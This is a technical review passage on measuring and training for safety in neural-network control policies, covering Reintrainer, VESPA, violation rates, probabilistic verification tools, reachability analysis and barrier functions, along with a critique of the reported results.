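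The gap is the distance from the required value to the nearest breakpoint among the property's relaxations. For example, a policy that should satisfy N(x) > 0 but satisfies only N(x) > -5 has a gap of 5.

Reintrainer measures the gap in only one parameter, which may be the wrong one. In the Pendulum task, the policy swings a pendulum upright, and the property requires the torque to stay between -1 and 1 near the top. By default, Reintrainer varies the lower limit. If the policy applies a torque of 1.5 there, lowering that limit never makes the property true, so the search can't find a breakpoint. The user would have to select the upper limit instead.

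Changing the reward to guide learning is called reward shaping. Reintrainer's basic penalty for a violation is

*penalty = f(gap) × depth × action term*

where the action term is usually a constant. Depth measures how far inside the property's region the violation occurs. Yang and colleagues reason that a violation near the edge deserves a smaller penalty because a small change would take the agent out of the region.

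For the Mountain Car rectangle (positions from -0.60 to -0.40, velocities from 0.03 to 0.07), their formula gives these depths if both inputs have equal weight:

| Position | Velocity | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| -0.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| -0.50 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| -0.50 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The last point is the deepest because 0.07 is the car's top speed, so the car can leave the region only by slowing to below 0.03. The measurements from the interpretation stage then give more weight to inputs that affect the output more.

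For Pendulum, Yang and colleagues use the factor

*f(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(-gap))*

which is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of 0. The gap can therefore change the penalty by at most a factor of two. How much it changes the penalty in practice depends on the parameter's units. In Mountain Car, Reintrainer by default varies the left end of the position interval, which is 0.20 wide, so the gap can't exceed 0.20. With the same formula, the factor would always lie between 0.50 and 0.55, and the penalty would hardly respond to the gap.

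The penalty also has an effect only when violations occur. If the agent rarely violates the property in practice but the verifier still shows that it can, Reintrainer can add generated counterexamples to the training data.

### Results on six control tasks

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with ordinary training and with Trainify (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022), an earlier system that also alternates training and verification. Trainify divides the range of possible states into boxes and gives the network the edges of a box instead of the exact state. The policy therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box, which makes it easier to verify. If a property fails in a box, Trainify splits the box and resumes training. For example, it might split a box covering Mountain Car positions from 0 to 0.2 into halves at 0.1, so the policy can learn a different action for each half.

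In the table, B1 and B2 are small mathematical systems, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside.

| Task | Required behaviour | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Don't accelerate left when moving right at speed in the valley | Proven | Falsified | Falsified |
| Cartpole | Push right near the left edge when the cart is moving right and the pole leans far right | Proven | Falsified | Falsified |
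| Pendulum | Don't apply a large torque near the top | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| B1 | Eventually reach the target | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| B2 | Eventually reach the target | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| Tora | Stay in the safe region | Proven | Falsified | Falsified |

Tora's verdicts were the same for two sizes of network. The properties for Mountain Car, Cartpole and Pendulum each cover a single decision. Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that a proof of this kind doesn't establish what happens over a whole run, so the Cartpole proof doesn't show that the pole stays up.

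The comparison favors Reintrainer, which keeps training until the verifier returns Proven, while ordinary training stops without a verifier check. A fairer test would continue or restart ordinary training until it also produced a policy that passed. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of Reintrainer's success comes from the penalties and how much from the extra attempts.

The Tora result is especially hard to attribute to the penalties. Yang and colleagues recorded no violations during training with any of the methods, so Reintrainer had nothing to penalise. The difference might come from a bonus that Reintrainer's formula allows for satisfying a property, from counterexamples that were not counted, or from chance. Jin, Tian and colleagues ran their own tests with networks of the same two sizes and a similar Tora property, and the policies from both Trainify and ordinary training passed.

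The next table gives the average reward over 100 test runs, where higher is better, and the training time in seconds.

| Task | Reward: Reintrainer | Reward: Trainify | Reward: ordinary | Time: Reintrainer | Time: Trainify | Time: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | -101.92 | -103.81 | -103.82 | 878 | 443 | 197 |
| Cartpole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 192 | 153 | 60 |
| Pendulum | -132.88 | -328.86 | -142.90 | 809 | 5,923 | 150 |
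| B1 | -119.14 | -122.00 | -122.00 | 84 | 304 | 80 |
| B2 | -20.77 | -23.72 | -20.85 | 140 | 25 | 54 |
| Tora, smaller network | -50 | -50 | -50 | 491 | 716 | 33 |
| Tora, larger network | -50 | -50 | -50 | 751 | 797 | 48 |

The results suggest that Reintrainer's policies satisfied the properties without an obvious loss of reward. They don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that it "significantly outperforms" the other methods in all cases. The rewards are identical on Cartpole and Tora. Reintrainer's lead over ordinary training is 1.9 on Mountain Car, with a standard error of 1.2, and 10 on Pendulum, with a standard error of 12. Its lead on B2 is also within the noise, and only its lead on B1 is clear. These standard errors reflect only the variation between test runs. Yang and colleagues appear to have tested one final policy per method, so a lucky or unlucky training run could also explain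 a difference.

Trainify's low Pendulum reward of -328.86 should also be treated with caution. Jin, Tian and colleagues reported -131 for Trainify on this task, about the same as their -133 for ordinary training. They used a different network, but the gap between -131 and -328.86 is large enough to suggest that Trainify was not working as intended in the later comparison. Their properties also concerned the states a system reaches, while the Mountain Car and Cartpole properties that Trainify failed concern which action the policy takes. Yang and colleagues point out that splitting boxes doesn't directly discourage a forbidden action.

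Reintrainer took between 1.05 and 16 times as long as ordinary training. The extra time is acceptable if it produces a proof, since even the slowest run took under 15 minutes. For training on real equipment, the number of violations along the way is more worrying. Reintrainer recorded more violations than ordinary training on four of the six tasks, including 400 against 68 on Pendulum, and fewer only on Mountain Car, with 96 against 117. Some of these violations may be generated counterexamples, which is the explanation Yang and colleagues give for Cartpole.

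Yang and colleagues list 5,000 training steps for the ordinary Pendulum policy, but in their settings learning starts only after 10,000 steps, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

### What the gap added on Pendulum

To test the parts of the penalty separately, Yang and colleagues trained Pendulum policies with six reward schemes, repeating each 20 times. They built up the penalty in stages. The second-to-last scheme in the table includes everything except the gap.

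If the figures after ± are standard deviations across the 20 repetitions, dividing them by √20 gives the standard errors. The last column shows the complete penalty's lead over each alternative, with the standard error of that lead.

| Penalty | Average reward | Standard error | Lead of complete penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | -146.53 ± 7.36 | 1.6 | 1.7 ± 2.7 |
| Constant | -153.65 ± 6.93 | 1.5 | 8.9 ± 2.6 |
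| Simple distance to the edges | -152.88 ± 10.60 | 2.4 | 8.1 ± 3.2 |
| Depth, inputs weighted equally | -148.61 ± 10.43 | 2.3 | 3.8 ± 3.2 |
| Depth, inputs weighted by effect | -151.94 ± 9.71 | 2.2 | 7.2 ± 3.1 |
| Complete penalty, with the gap | -144.79 ± 9.58 | 2.1 | |

The lead over ordinary training is 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The lead over a constant penalty is 3.4 standard errors and is probably real. Adding the gap improved the reward by 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker because this is one of five comparisons.

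The simpler depth penalty, which omits both the gap and the weighting by effect, did about as well as the full one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weighting hurt because Pendulum trains quickly. Reinfier measured the inputs' effects before the network had started learning, when they were meaningless.

The gap may also have helped simply by reducing the penalty, which pulls the policy away from maximising its ordinary reward. A small gap cuts the penalty by up to half. Halving the penalty in every round, without any breakpoint searches, might have worked equally well, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

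The experiment's main limitation is that it measured reward, and ordinary training had already produced a Pendulum policy that satisfied the property. Testing whether the gap makes policies safer would require running the same comparison on Mountain Car or Cartpole and counting how many of the 20 policies passed with each penalty.

### Does the penalty change which policy is best?

Yang and colleagues argue that their shaped reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Suppose each state s has a score ψ(s), and the program adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to the next state s':

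*γψ(s') - ψ(s)*

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Over a long run, each state's score is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's score remains. This changes every policy's total reward from that state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

To make their penalty fit this pattern, Yang and colleagues use a step called traceback, which combines the penalties from neighbouring steps. For a forbidden action, the shaped reward at step t is

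*F̃(t) = F(t) - F(t - 1)/λ + μF̃(t + 1)*

where F is the basic penalty, entered as a negative number. The middle term refunds the previous step's penalty, and the last term passes part of the shaped reward back to earlier steps. With λ = γ = 0.99 and μ = 0, a penalty of 1 brings a refund of about 1.01 at the next step. After discounting, the refund is worth exactly 1.

The argument is approximate because it drops the last term, on the grounds that μ is typically small. It also assumes that λ equals the discount factor and that the penalty depends only on the state, although it depends on the action too. For forbidden actions, this last simplification matters little, because the refund arrives whatever the agent does next.

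More importantly, if later steps fully cancel the penalty, the agent has no lasting reason to obey the property. If the policy with the highest reward breaks the property, it still has the highest reward after shaping, unless the violation comes at the very end of a run, when no later step can cancel the penalty. The penalty could still help the agent learn faster, or steer it towards a safe policy when several policies are equally good.

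The argument doesn't apply to Pendulum, where Yang and colleagues didn't use traceback because the property covers only one step, as do the Mountain Car and Cartpole properties. Without a refund, the penalty can make an unsafe policy score worse than a safe one, as an engineer would want, but it can also change which policy is optimal. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) for robot navigation, where the shortest route may pass through an obstacle that a safe policy has to go around.

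### Training on counterexamples

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the test that Reintrainer lacks. It starts with an unsafe policy and uses a verifier to find groups of states that lead to a failure. It then traces these states back several steps, to a point where the agent may still be able to recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. The reward stays the same, but the agent gets more practice in situations that ordinary training might rarely or never reach.

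For Cartpole, *VESPA* measured how many steps the verifier could prove safe from every permitted starting state. The average rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. The same loop without counterexamples took ten rounds to reach what *VESPA* achieved in two. This comparison supports using verification results in training, because both versions repeated training and checking.

In a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the flag within 200 steps from every starting position. The runs were not all independent, because two runs started from each initial policy.

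König and colleagues' Cartpole results also show why reward is a poor substitute for a safety test. The verifier couldn't prove any of the policies with near-maximum reward safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. However, the policies were decision trees, which choose actions through a series of simple thresholds and are easier to verify than neural networks. The training also used the locations of failures, not the size of a margin, so the results don't show that a breakpoint would be equally useful.

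### Training on the amount of violation

Marchesini and colleagues use a different number as the training signal, the "violation", which is the share of a property's input region in which the policy chooses the forbidden action. Whenever the robot enters a region covered by a property, the program samples states from that region, runs the network on each to estimate the violation, and subtracts the estimate from the reward.

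This is much faster than a breakpoint search. In a test on three navigation properties, an exact calculation took an average of two minutes and 37 seconds, while an estimate from 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds and had an average error of 0.69%. The program can therefore update the penalty throughout training, while Reintrainer measures the gap only between rounds.

The penalty also gives the agent information about nearby states it has not yet tried, whereas an ordinary collision penalty gives it information only about the state in which it collided. Marchesini and colleagues compared the two penalties with ordinary training and with a method that tries to keep collisions below a set limit. The table shows the results in an environment the robots had not seen during training, averaged over the best policies from ten training runs.

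| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 |
| Collision limit | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 |

The collision cost was about 30% lower with the violation penalty than with the collision penalty, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The robots also reached more goals, but the extra safety still meant reaching fewer than with ordinary training.

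Part of the improvement may come from knowledge in the properties that the collision penalty lacks, such as how close an obstacle has to be before a forward move is dangerous. To reduce the need for such knowledge, the program can create a new property after a collision, forbidding the action that led to it in a small area around the state where it was taken. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also design properties during training. A later journal paper, *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), adds probabilistic guarantees for the sampled estimate and again reports fewer unsafe states than existing methods.

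Sampling can miss a small area of failures, so an estimated violation of zero doesn't prove that a property holds. When Marchesini and colleagues checked their trained policies with an exact method, the average violation was above zero for every kind of training, including their own. Reintrainer requires a verifier to prove the property before training ends. This requirement would be a useful addition here, and it doesn't depend on using the gap as the penalty.

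## What does a wide margin not show, and which other measures show it?

A safety margin measures only the distance to the nearest failure, so it can't show how widespread failures are. The violation penalty that Marchesini and colleagues used in training depends on this.

Suppose the one-input network from the earlier sections, N(x) = 3 - 2·ReLU(x - 1) + 4·ReLU(x - 3), must keep its output at 0 or above for every x from 0 to 5. It fails between 2.5 and 3.5, which is 20% of the range. If its second neuron switched on at 2.55 instead of 3, it would fail only between 2.5 and 2.6, which is 2% of the range. A search that extends the region from 0 to t finds the same breakpoint, 2.5, for both networks.

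Their output margins are -1 and -0.1, but an output margin measures how deep a failure is, not how much of the input range it covers. A network whose output fell to -10 between 2.5 and 2.6 would have a far worse output margin than either, but would fail on only 2% of the range.

### What share of the inputs fails?

In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the violation rate:

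*violation rate = size of the failing part of P / size of P*

A region's size is its length for one input, its area for two and its volume for more. ProVe is a tool for checking broad rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right". These rules cover so many situations that a trained policy almost always breaks them somewhere, so the verdict is nearly always Falsified. ProVe splits the region into boxes, as a branch-and-bound verifier does, but continues after the first counterexample. It stops when the policy either always obeys the rule or always breaks it in each box, or when the boxes reach a minimum size set by the user.

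They tested six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had all earned the maximum reward on two rules, one against turning towards a close intruder on the left and one against turning towards a close intruder on the right. They then compared each network's advice with the correct advice in a data set of dangerous encounters.

| Violation rate (approximate) | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
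| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

Reward didn't distinguish these networks, but the violation rate ranked them in the same order as the collision estimates did. However, Corsi and colleagues chose the six networks to spread evenly over the range, so the table doesn't show whether the violation rate could distinguish a network at 10% from one at 12%.

On two robot tasks, they also tracked the violation rate during training. It started low, because an untrained robot barely moves, and was lowest once the robot had learned the task. Late in training it rose again as the robots found shorter and riskier paths, but the success rate did not reflect this increase.

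A controller could also use the list of failing boxes to block forbidden actions. For a robot arm, Corsi and colleagues calculated that searching the whole list before each movement would take less than the 0.01 seconds the movement takes. But with a violation rate of 12%, the search would take about a second, which is too slow.

### Exact, bounded and sampled shares

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* named the task of measuring the exact share of the region that fails. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues describe the exact method, which repeatedly halves the region and calls a verifier on each piece until every piece is entirely safe or entirely failing. Here is how it works on the one-input network.

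| Cut at | Piece settled | Known to fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 to 2.5, safe | 0% | 50% |
| 3.75 | 3.75 to 5, safe | 0% | 25% |
| 3.125 | 2.5 to 3.125, failing | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3.4375 | 3.125 to 3.4375, failing | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 3.59375 | 3.59375 to 3.75, safe | 18.75% | 3.125% |

(The point 2.5 is safe, but a single point has no length.) After five cuts, the failing share lies between 18.75% and 21.875%. Halving never lands exactly on 3.5, so the method also needs a smallest piece size.

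Counting is harder than verification because it has to settle every piece, while an ordinary verifier call can stop at the first counterexample. The problem is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions exist. Marzari and colleagues add that no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed-factor approximation unless P = NP.

Their own method, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with sampling. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them pass, it records the box as safe, and if all of them fail, it records the box as failing. Otherwise, it splits the box. If more than 0.5% of a box fails, the chance that all 3,500 samples pass is at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about two in 100 million. That is small enough to give 99.9% confidence in a map of 10,000 boxes. But up to 0.5% of the inputs in each "safe" box may fail, so the map isn't a proof.

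For one network with two inputs, the exact method took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the region was safe. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and reported 78.5%. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 61 seconds and reported 64.7%, while testing a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 67.6%. Random sampling is therefore enough for someone who needs only the percentage of inputs that are safe. In its extra minute, ε-ProVe also maps where the safe inputs are, which is necessary for a run-time guard or targeted retraining.

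Guaranteed bounds are also possible without finishing the count. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, add up the certainly safe pieces and the certainly failing pieces separately, as in the table above, and cut the largest undecided pieces first. They compared their bounds with those from the other two methods on one property of three ACAS Xu networks.

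| Network | Exact share failing (time) | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after an hour | ε-ProVe's upper limit (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

For two of the three networks, the guaranteed upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the limit ε-ProVe reached after about a minute. But the guaranteed bound was both tighter and quicker in only 13 of a larger set of 36 cases, so sampling is still useful. Boetius and colleagues tested at most eight inputs, and their one problem with eight inputs exceeded the one-hour limit.

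A user who wants a map of the failing region again has to choose between certainty and speed. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares mapping methods on four control tasks. On the slowest task, PREMAP mapped 78.7% of the region without errors in 656 seconds. RF-ProVe, a successor to ε-ProVe, mapped 90.1% in 66 seconds, with an error of 0.3%.

### How likely are the failing inputs?

A violation rate weights every input in the region equally, so it can be higher or lower than the real probability of failure. If the one-input network received only inputs between 2.5 and 3.5, it would fail every time despite a violation rate of 20%. If 99% of its inputs fell between 0 and 2, with the rest spread evenly from 2 to 5, it would fail about 0.33% of the time. Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the real probability of failure. In Cartpole, the policy did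 rarely visit the failing states in 10,000 runs, but the first example shows that the bound doesn't hold in general.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the property. Plain sampling works poorly when failures are rare, so they reach them in stages:

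1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the distribution and rank them by how close they come to breaking the property.
2. Keep the closest 10% and note the output level they have all reached.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again. Then move each one at random many times, rejecting any move that falls short of that level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches an actual violation, and multiply the fractions kept.

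If seven rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% of the last batch break the property, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁷ × 0.4, or four in 100 million. At that rate, plain sampling would need an average of 25 million draws to find one failure. The levels are output limits like those a breakpoint search varies, so the method also estimates how often the network violates each of the stricter limits used in those rounds.

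Webb and colleagues tested this on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. The staged method found a failure for all 172, typically in three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and missed eight of them, even with ten billion draws. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

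The method stops searching below a chosen probability, and it uses near-failures to find failures. It could therefore estimate zero even when a small region of inputs fails, if the inputs around that region pass by a wide margin.

A user who has a tolerable failure rate in mind doesn't need the exact probability. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO to test whether the failing share is below a threshold θ. The user also chooses an error η and a risk δ:

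- If the true share is at most θ, PROVERO answers yes with probability at least 1 - δ.
- If it is above θ + η, PROVERO answers no with probability at least 1 - δ.

In between, either answer is acceptable. Estimating the share directly to within 0.001, with 99% confidence, would take over 55 million runs of the network. PROVERO starts with easier questions, such as whether the share is far above the threshold, and stops as soon as one of them decides the answer. It needed about 80,000 runs per image on a set of digit classifiers. It needs no access to a network's weights, and it worked on photograph classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units, which are far too large for complete verifiers.

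Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, an incomplete verifier, on the digit classifiers. For disturbances above 0.05, ERAN was inconclusive on more than half of the images, while PROVERO returned yes or no on over 95% of those cases. However, a proof from ERAN rules out any failure in the neighbourhood, whereas a yes from PROVERO, at the settings used, could leave up to 0.11% of it failing.

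They also searched for the largest disturbance at which the failing share stays below 0.1%, which they called adversarial hardness. This resembles a critical epsilon, but properties about a share aren't guaranteed to form a nested family, because a larger region can contain a smaller proportion of failures. For the one-input network, "at most 25% of the inputs from 0 to t fail" is true up to t = 3.33, false until t = 4, and true again from there, so a bisection could miss both breakpoints.

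Later methods give firmer guarantees. The bounds of Boetius and colleagues also work for many non-uniform distributions. On 125 questions about how ACAS Xu advice changes under small disturbances, computing them took an average of 21 seconds, compared with the 33 minutes reported for an earlier exact tool on faster hardware. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists PT-LiRPA (2025), which bounds the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular kind of noise.

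### When the distance matters more

An adversary who can choose the input will look for the nearest failure, however rare failures are. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to that failure may then matter more than the probability that a randomly drawn input causes one.

With many inputs, the failing share can be tiny even when there are failures close to the original input. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.1, and a classifier fails whenever every change is below 0.05. The failing images cover half the range of each pixel, so their share is 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. No sampling method would find one by chance, yet the classifier fails on the undisturbed image. For a policy with two inputs, the same kind of failure would cover a quarter of the region and be easy to find.

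A margin also requires no input distribution, because a proof over a region holds for any distribution of inputs inside it. This helps when nobody knows how often each input will occur. The states a policy encounters depend on its own actions, so even a careful estimate of their distribution can become wrong after more training or in a new environment.

The two approaches can be combined. If a property holds throughout a region, the probability that it fails is at most the probability that the input falls outside that region. Suppose a policy's critical epsilon in some state is 0.02, and the sensor error exceeds 0.02 once in a million readings. Noise can then change the action in that state at most once in a million readings, however the smaller errors are distributed.

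The distance to the nearest failure can still be the wrong measure for some defences. Randomized smoothing, for example, gives an answer that depends on the share of nearby inputs that fail. Baluta and colleagues describe two classifiers. One has a wider margin but gives mostly wrong answers beyond it, and the other has a small region of wrong answers close to the input. After smoothing, only the second classifies the input correctly.

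On real classifiers, the two kinds of measure often agree. Across 38 networks, the correlation between adversarial hardness and the smallest disturbance found by an attack averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another. Each network's correlation is across 25 images, so exceptions like the one in the sketch are still possible.

### What happens over a whole run?

All the measures so far concern single decisions. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and may drift sideways by at most 10 centimetres per step. A policy that always drifts left by 5 centimetres passes with a margin of 5 centimetres, but after 20 steps it hits a wall that was one metre away.

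Reachability analysis follows the system through time. From a set of starting states, the tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats this from each new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

The sets tend to grow too large. Suppose the state is a number x, the policy's action is -x/2, and the next state is their sum, so x halves at every step. A tool that bounds the state and the action separately ignores that the action depends on the state. Starting from -1 to 1, it adds an action between -0.5 and 0.5 and gets -1.5 to 1.5, then -2.25 to 2.25. If states beyond 2 are unsafe, the tool can't prove even two steps safe, although the real system never leaves its starting range. Better tools track this dependence or split the starting set, but Marzari and colleagues note in their survey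 that the excess still grows with the number of steps.

With a barrier function, one can prove runs of any length safe by checking a single step for all states, rather than following each run step by step. The function gives each state a number that is low at the start and high in unsafe states, and that never rises from one step to the next. In the example, the size of x works because it starts at 1 or less and never increases, so it never reaches 2.

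The same function can bound a probability when chance disturbs the system. Suppose each step either sets x to 0 or multiplies it by 1.5, with equal chances. The size of x can rise, so the proof of "never" fails, but on average it falls to 75% of its previous value. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level (a standard result in probability). Starting from 1, the chance of reaching 2 is therefore at most 1/2. The true chance is 1/4, since x has to grow twice in a row. A tool can thus try for a yes-or-no guarantee first and, if that fails, bound the probability instead.

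But someone has to find such a function, often by training a second neural network that must itself be verified. Marzari and colleagues say this approach shifts the burden of verification rather than removing it. The approach also needs a model of the environment, and the guarantee is only as good as that model.

Simulation gives a weaker guarantee with little computation. If 3,000 independent runs from random starting states all stay safe, the failure probability per run is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the simulator and starting states are realistic.

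The July 2026 survey calls scalability "the dominant bottleneck" for guarantees over many steps. Requirements written in temporal logic make scaling harder, because the tool has to combine the environment with a second model that tracks progress through the requirement, and the combined model can be exponentially larger. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to say which method scales best. For single decisions, the survey finds that tools based on propagating bounds settle many more properties of control policies than exact solvers do in the same time.

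### Scores from dynamical systems

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat the policy and its environment as one moving system and measure how quickly neighbouring runs separate. If a small change in the starting state grows by at most a factor g over T steps, the separation rate is

*σ = ln(g) / T*

They build three scores from simulations:

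- Mean Boundary Repulsion is the average of σ over the safe positions next to obstacles. They take a high value to mean that the policy steers firmly away.
- Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS) measures how strongly runs collect in places other than the goal. It adds up the peaks outside the goal in a map of where runs end, and divides by the peak at the goal.
- The temporally aware version (TASAS) weights each of those peaks by the share of new runs from there that never reach the goal.

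The last two measures can reveal faults that single-decision margins miss. In a maze with a U-shaped trap, a trained policy had an ASAS of 1.23 but a TASAS of only 0.07, so most of the places where runs collected were stops on the way to the goal. For a policy that lands a spacecraft, both scores were 3.90, which suggests that many runs got stuck. But Nasir and Zenati varied only the craft's position and set its other six state variables to zero, so these starting states may be unlike those of a normal landing.

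The repulsion score is less convincing. In a maze with scattered blocks, it was slightly higher before training (0.0845) than at the end (0.0807). Fast separation near an obstacle might mean that the policy steers around it on either side, but it also means that small errors have large effects. Elsewhere in the same framework, a high σ counts against the policy.

The framework also gives a stability guarantee. Two runs that start a distance d apart in a region end at most d × e^(σT) apart, where σ is the highest rate in that region. For a pendulum policy with σ = 0.7158 and T = 20, the guarantee keeps the final distance below 0.05 only if the starting distance is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is smaller than the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1, so the guarantee has little practical value here. It also depends on estimates of σ from a grid, which might miss a higher value between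 grid points.

The amount of computation is proportional to the number of grid points times the number of steps. With 100 values per variable, a grid over two state variables has 10,000 points, but one over the spacecraft's eight would have 10¹⁶.

### Units, properties and impossible inputs

The choice of units can change which input looks most fragile, as with the ranking of Aurora's inputs. Suppose a Mountain Car policy keeps its action until the position changes by 0.018 or the velocity by 0.007, and typical sensor errors are 0.002 for position and 0.0035 for velocity.

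| Scale | Position | Velocity | More fragile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 0.018 | 0.007 | velocity |
| Share of the full range | 1% | 5% | position |
| Multiples of the sensor error | 9 | 2 | velocity |

The usual choice is to divide the margin by the input's range. Boetius and colleagues, for example, let two ACAS Xu inputs vary by up to 5% of their ranges. If the concern is sensor noise, the sensor error is a better scale, because the margin then shows how unusual a reading would have to be to reach the breakpoint. Corsi and colleagues similarly used the precision of a robot's laser scanner to set the smallest box worth checking.

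Changing units does not affect the violation rate, because measuring velocity in thousandths multiplies the failing volume and the total volume by the same factor. The rate still depends on the region the user chooses, since widening the region without adding failures lowers it.

Each of these measures covers only the property someone wrote down. Corsi and colleagues also tested a network that satisfies all 15 properties used to judge ACAS Xu. By their estimate, it still led to collisions in 0.56% of the dangerous encounters, so wider margins on those properties wouldn't have ruled out these collisions.

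The nearest violation may also be an input that can't occur, like the latency ratios below 1 in the Aurora searches. Removing impossible inputs shrinks the region and relaxes the property, so the margin can only grow or stay the same. Limits on a single feature can be included in its constraint interval. A relation between features, such as "the current delay is at least the minimum delay", requires an extra inequality in the pre-condition.

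For a probability, the correction is a division:

*P(failure, given a possible input) = P(failure and possible) / P(possible)*

Suppose 10% of the inputs in a box fail, half of the inputs are possible, and 2% are both possible and failing. The corrected failure rate, counting only possible inputs, is 2% / 50% = 4%.

Determining which states a policy can reach is harder. Reachability analysis produces sets that contain every reachable state, so a proof over them is valid, but a counterexample might be a state that never occurs. A failure in a state recorded in simulation is real, but a proof that covers only recorded states misses any that the simulation didn't visit. When a verifier returns a counterexample outside the recorded states, the user can search for a run that leads to it before counting it as a failure of the policy.

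This is worse for policies with memory, whose actions depend on internal numbers built up over earlier steps. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, standard methods can't identify which combinations of those numbers could arise from a real sequence of steps. The margin may therefore be far too small.

### Which measure to use

The times in the table, except those for the safety margin, come from the experiments described in this section. They would differ on other networks and computers.

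| Measure | What it quantifies | Guarantee | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Distance to the first violation | Holds for every input up to the Proven end | About ten verifier calls for one parameter, from seconds to hours each | An adversary may choose the inputs, or their distribution is unknown |
| Exact violation rate | Share of the region that fails | Exact, down to the smallest piece | Hours for ACAS Xu | Small networks, when the precise figure matters |
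| Bounds on the rate or probability | The same, or the chance of failure under a known distribution | Certain upper and lower bounds | Seconds to an hour, with up to about seven inputs | Comparing small policies that all fail somewhere |
| Sampled map (ε-ProVe) | Where the safe and failing inputs are | With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each safe box fails | Under a second to about a minute | Retraining or a run-time guard |
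| Staged sampling | Probability of rare failures | Any failure found is real, but the probability is an estimate | Seconds to 15 minutes | Rare failures under a known distribution |
| Threshold test (PROVERO) | Whether the failing share is below a limit | Correct with a chosen confidence and error | About 30 seconds per image for digit classifiers, up to 33 minutes for large ones | Large networks, or no access to the weights |
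| Reachability analysis | States the system can reach in k steps | Certain, if the model of the environment is right | Rises steeply with steps and state variables | Short runs with known dynamics |
| Barrier function | Safety over runs of any length | Certain, or a bound on the probability, if the model is right | Finding the function and verifying it | Long runs with known dynamics |
| ASAS and TASAS | Places where runs get stuck | None | Grid points × steps, plus extra runs | Exploring systems with two or three state variables |
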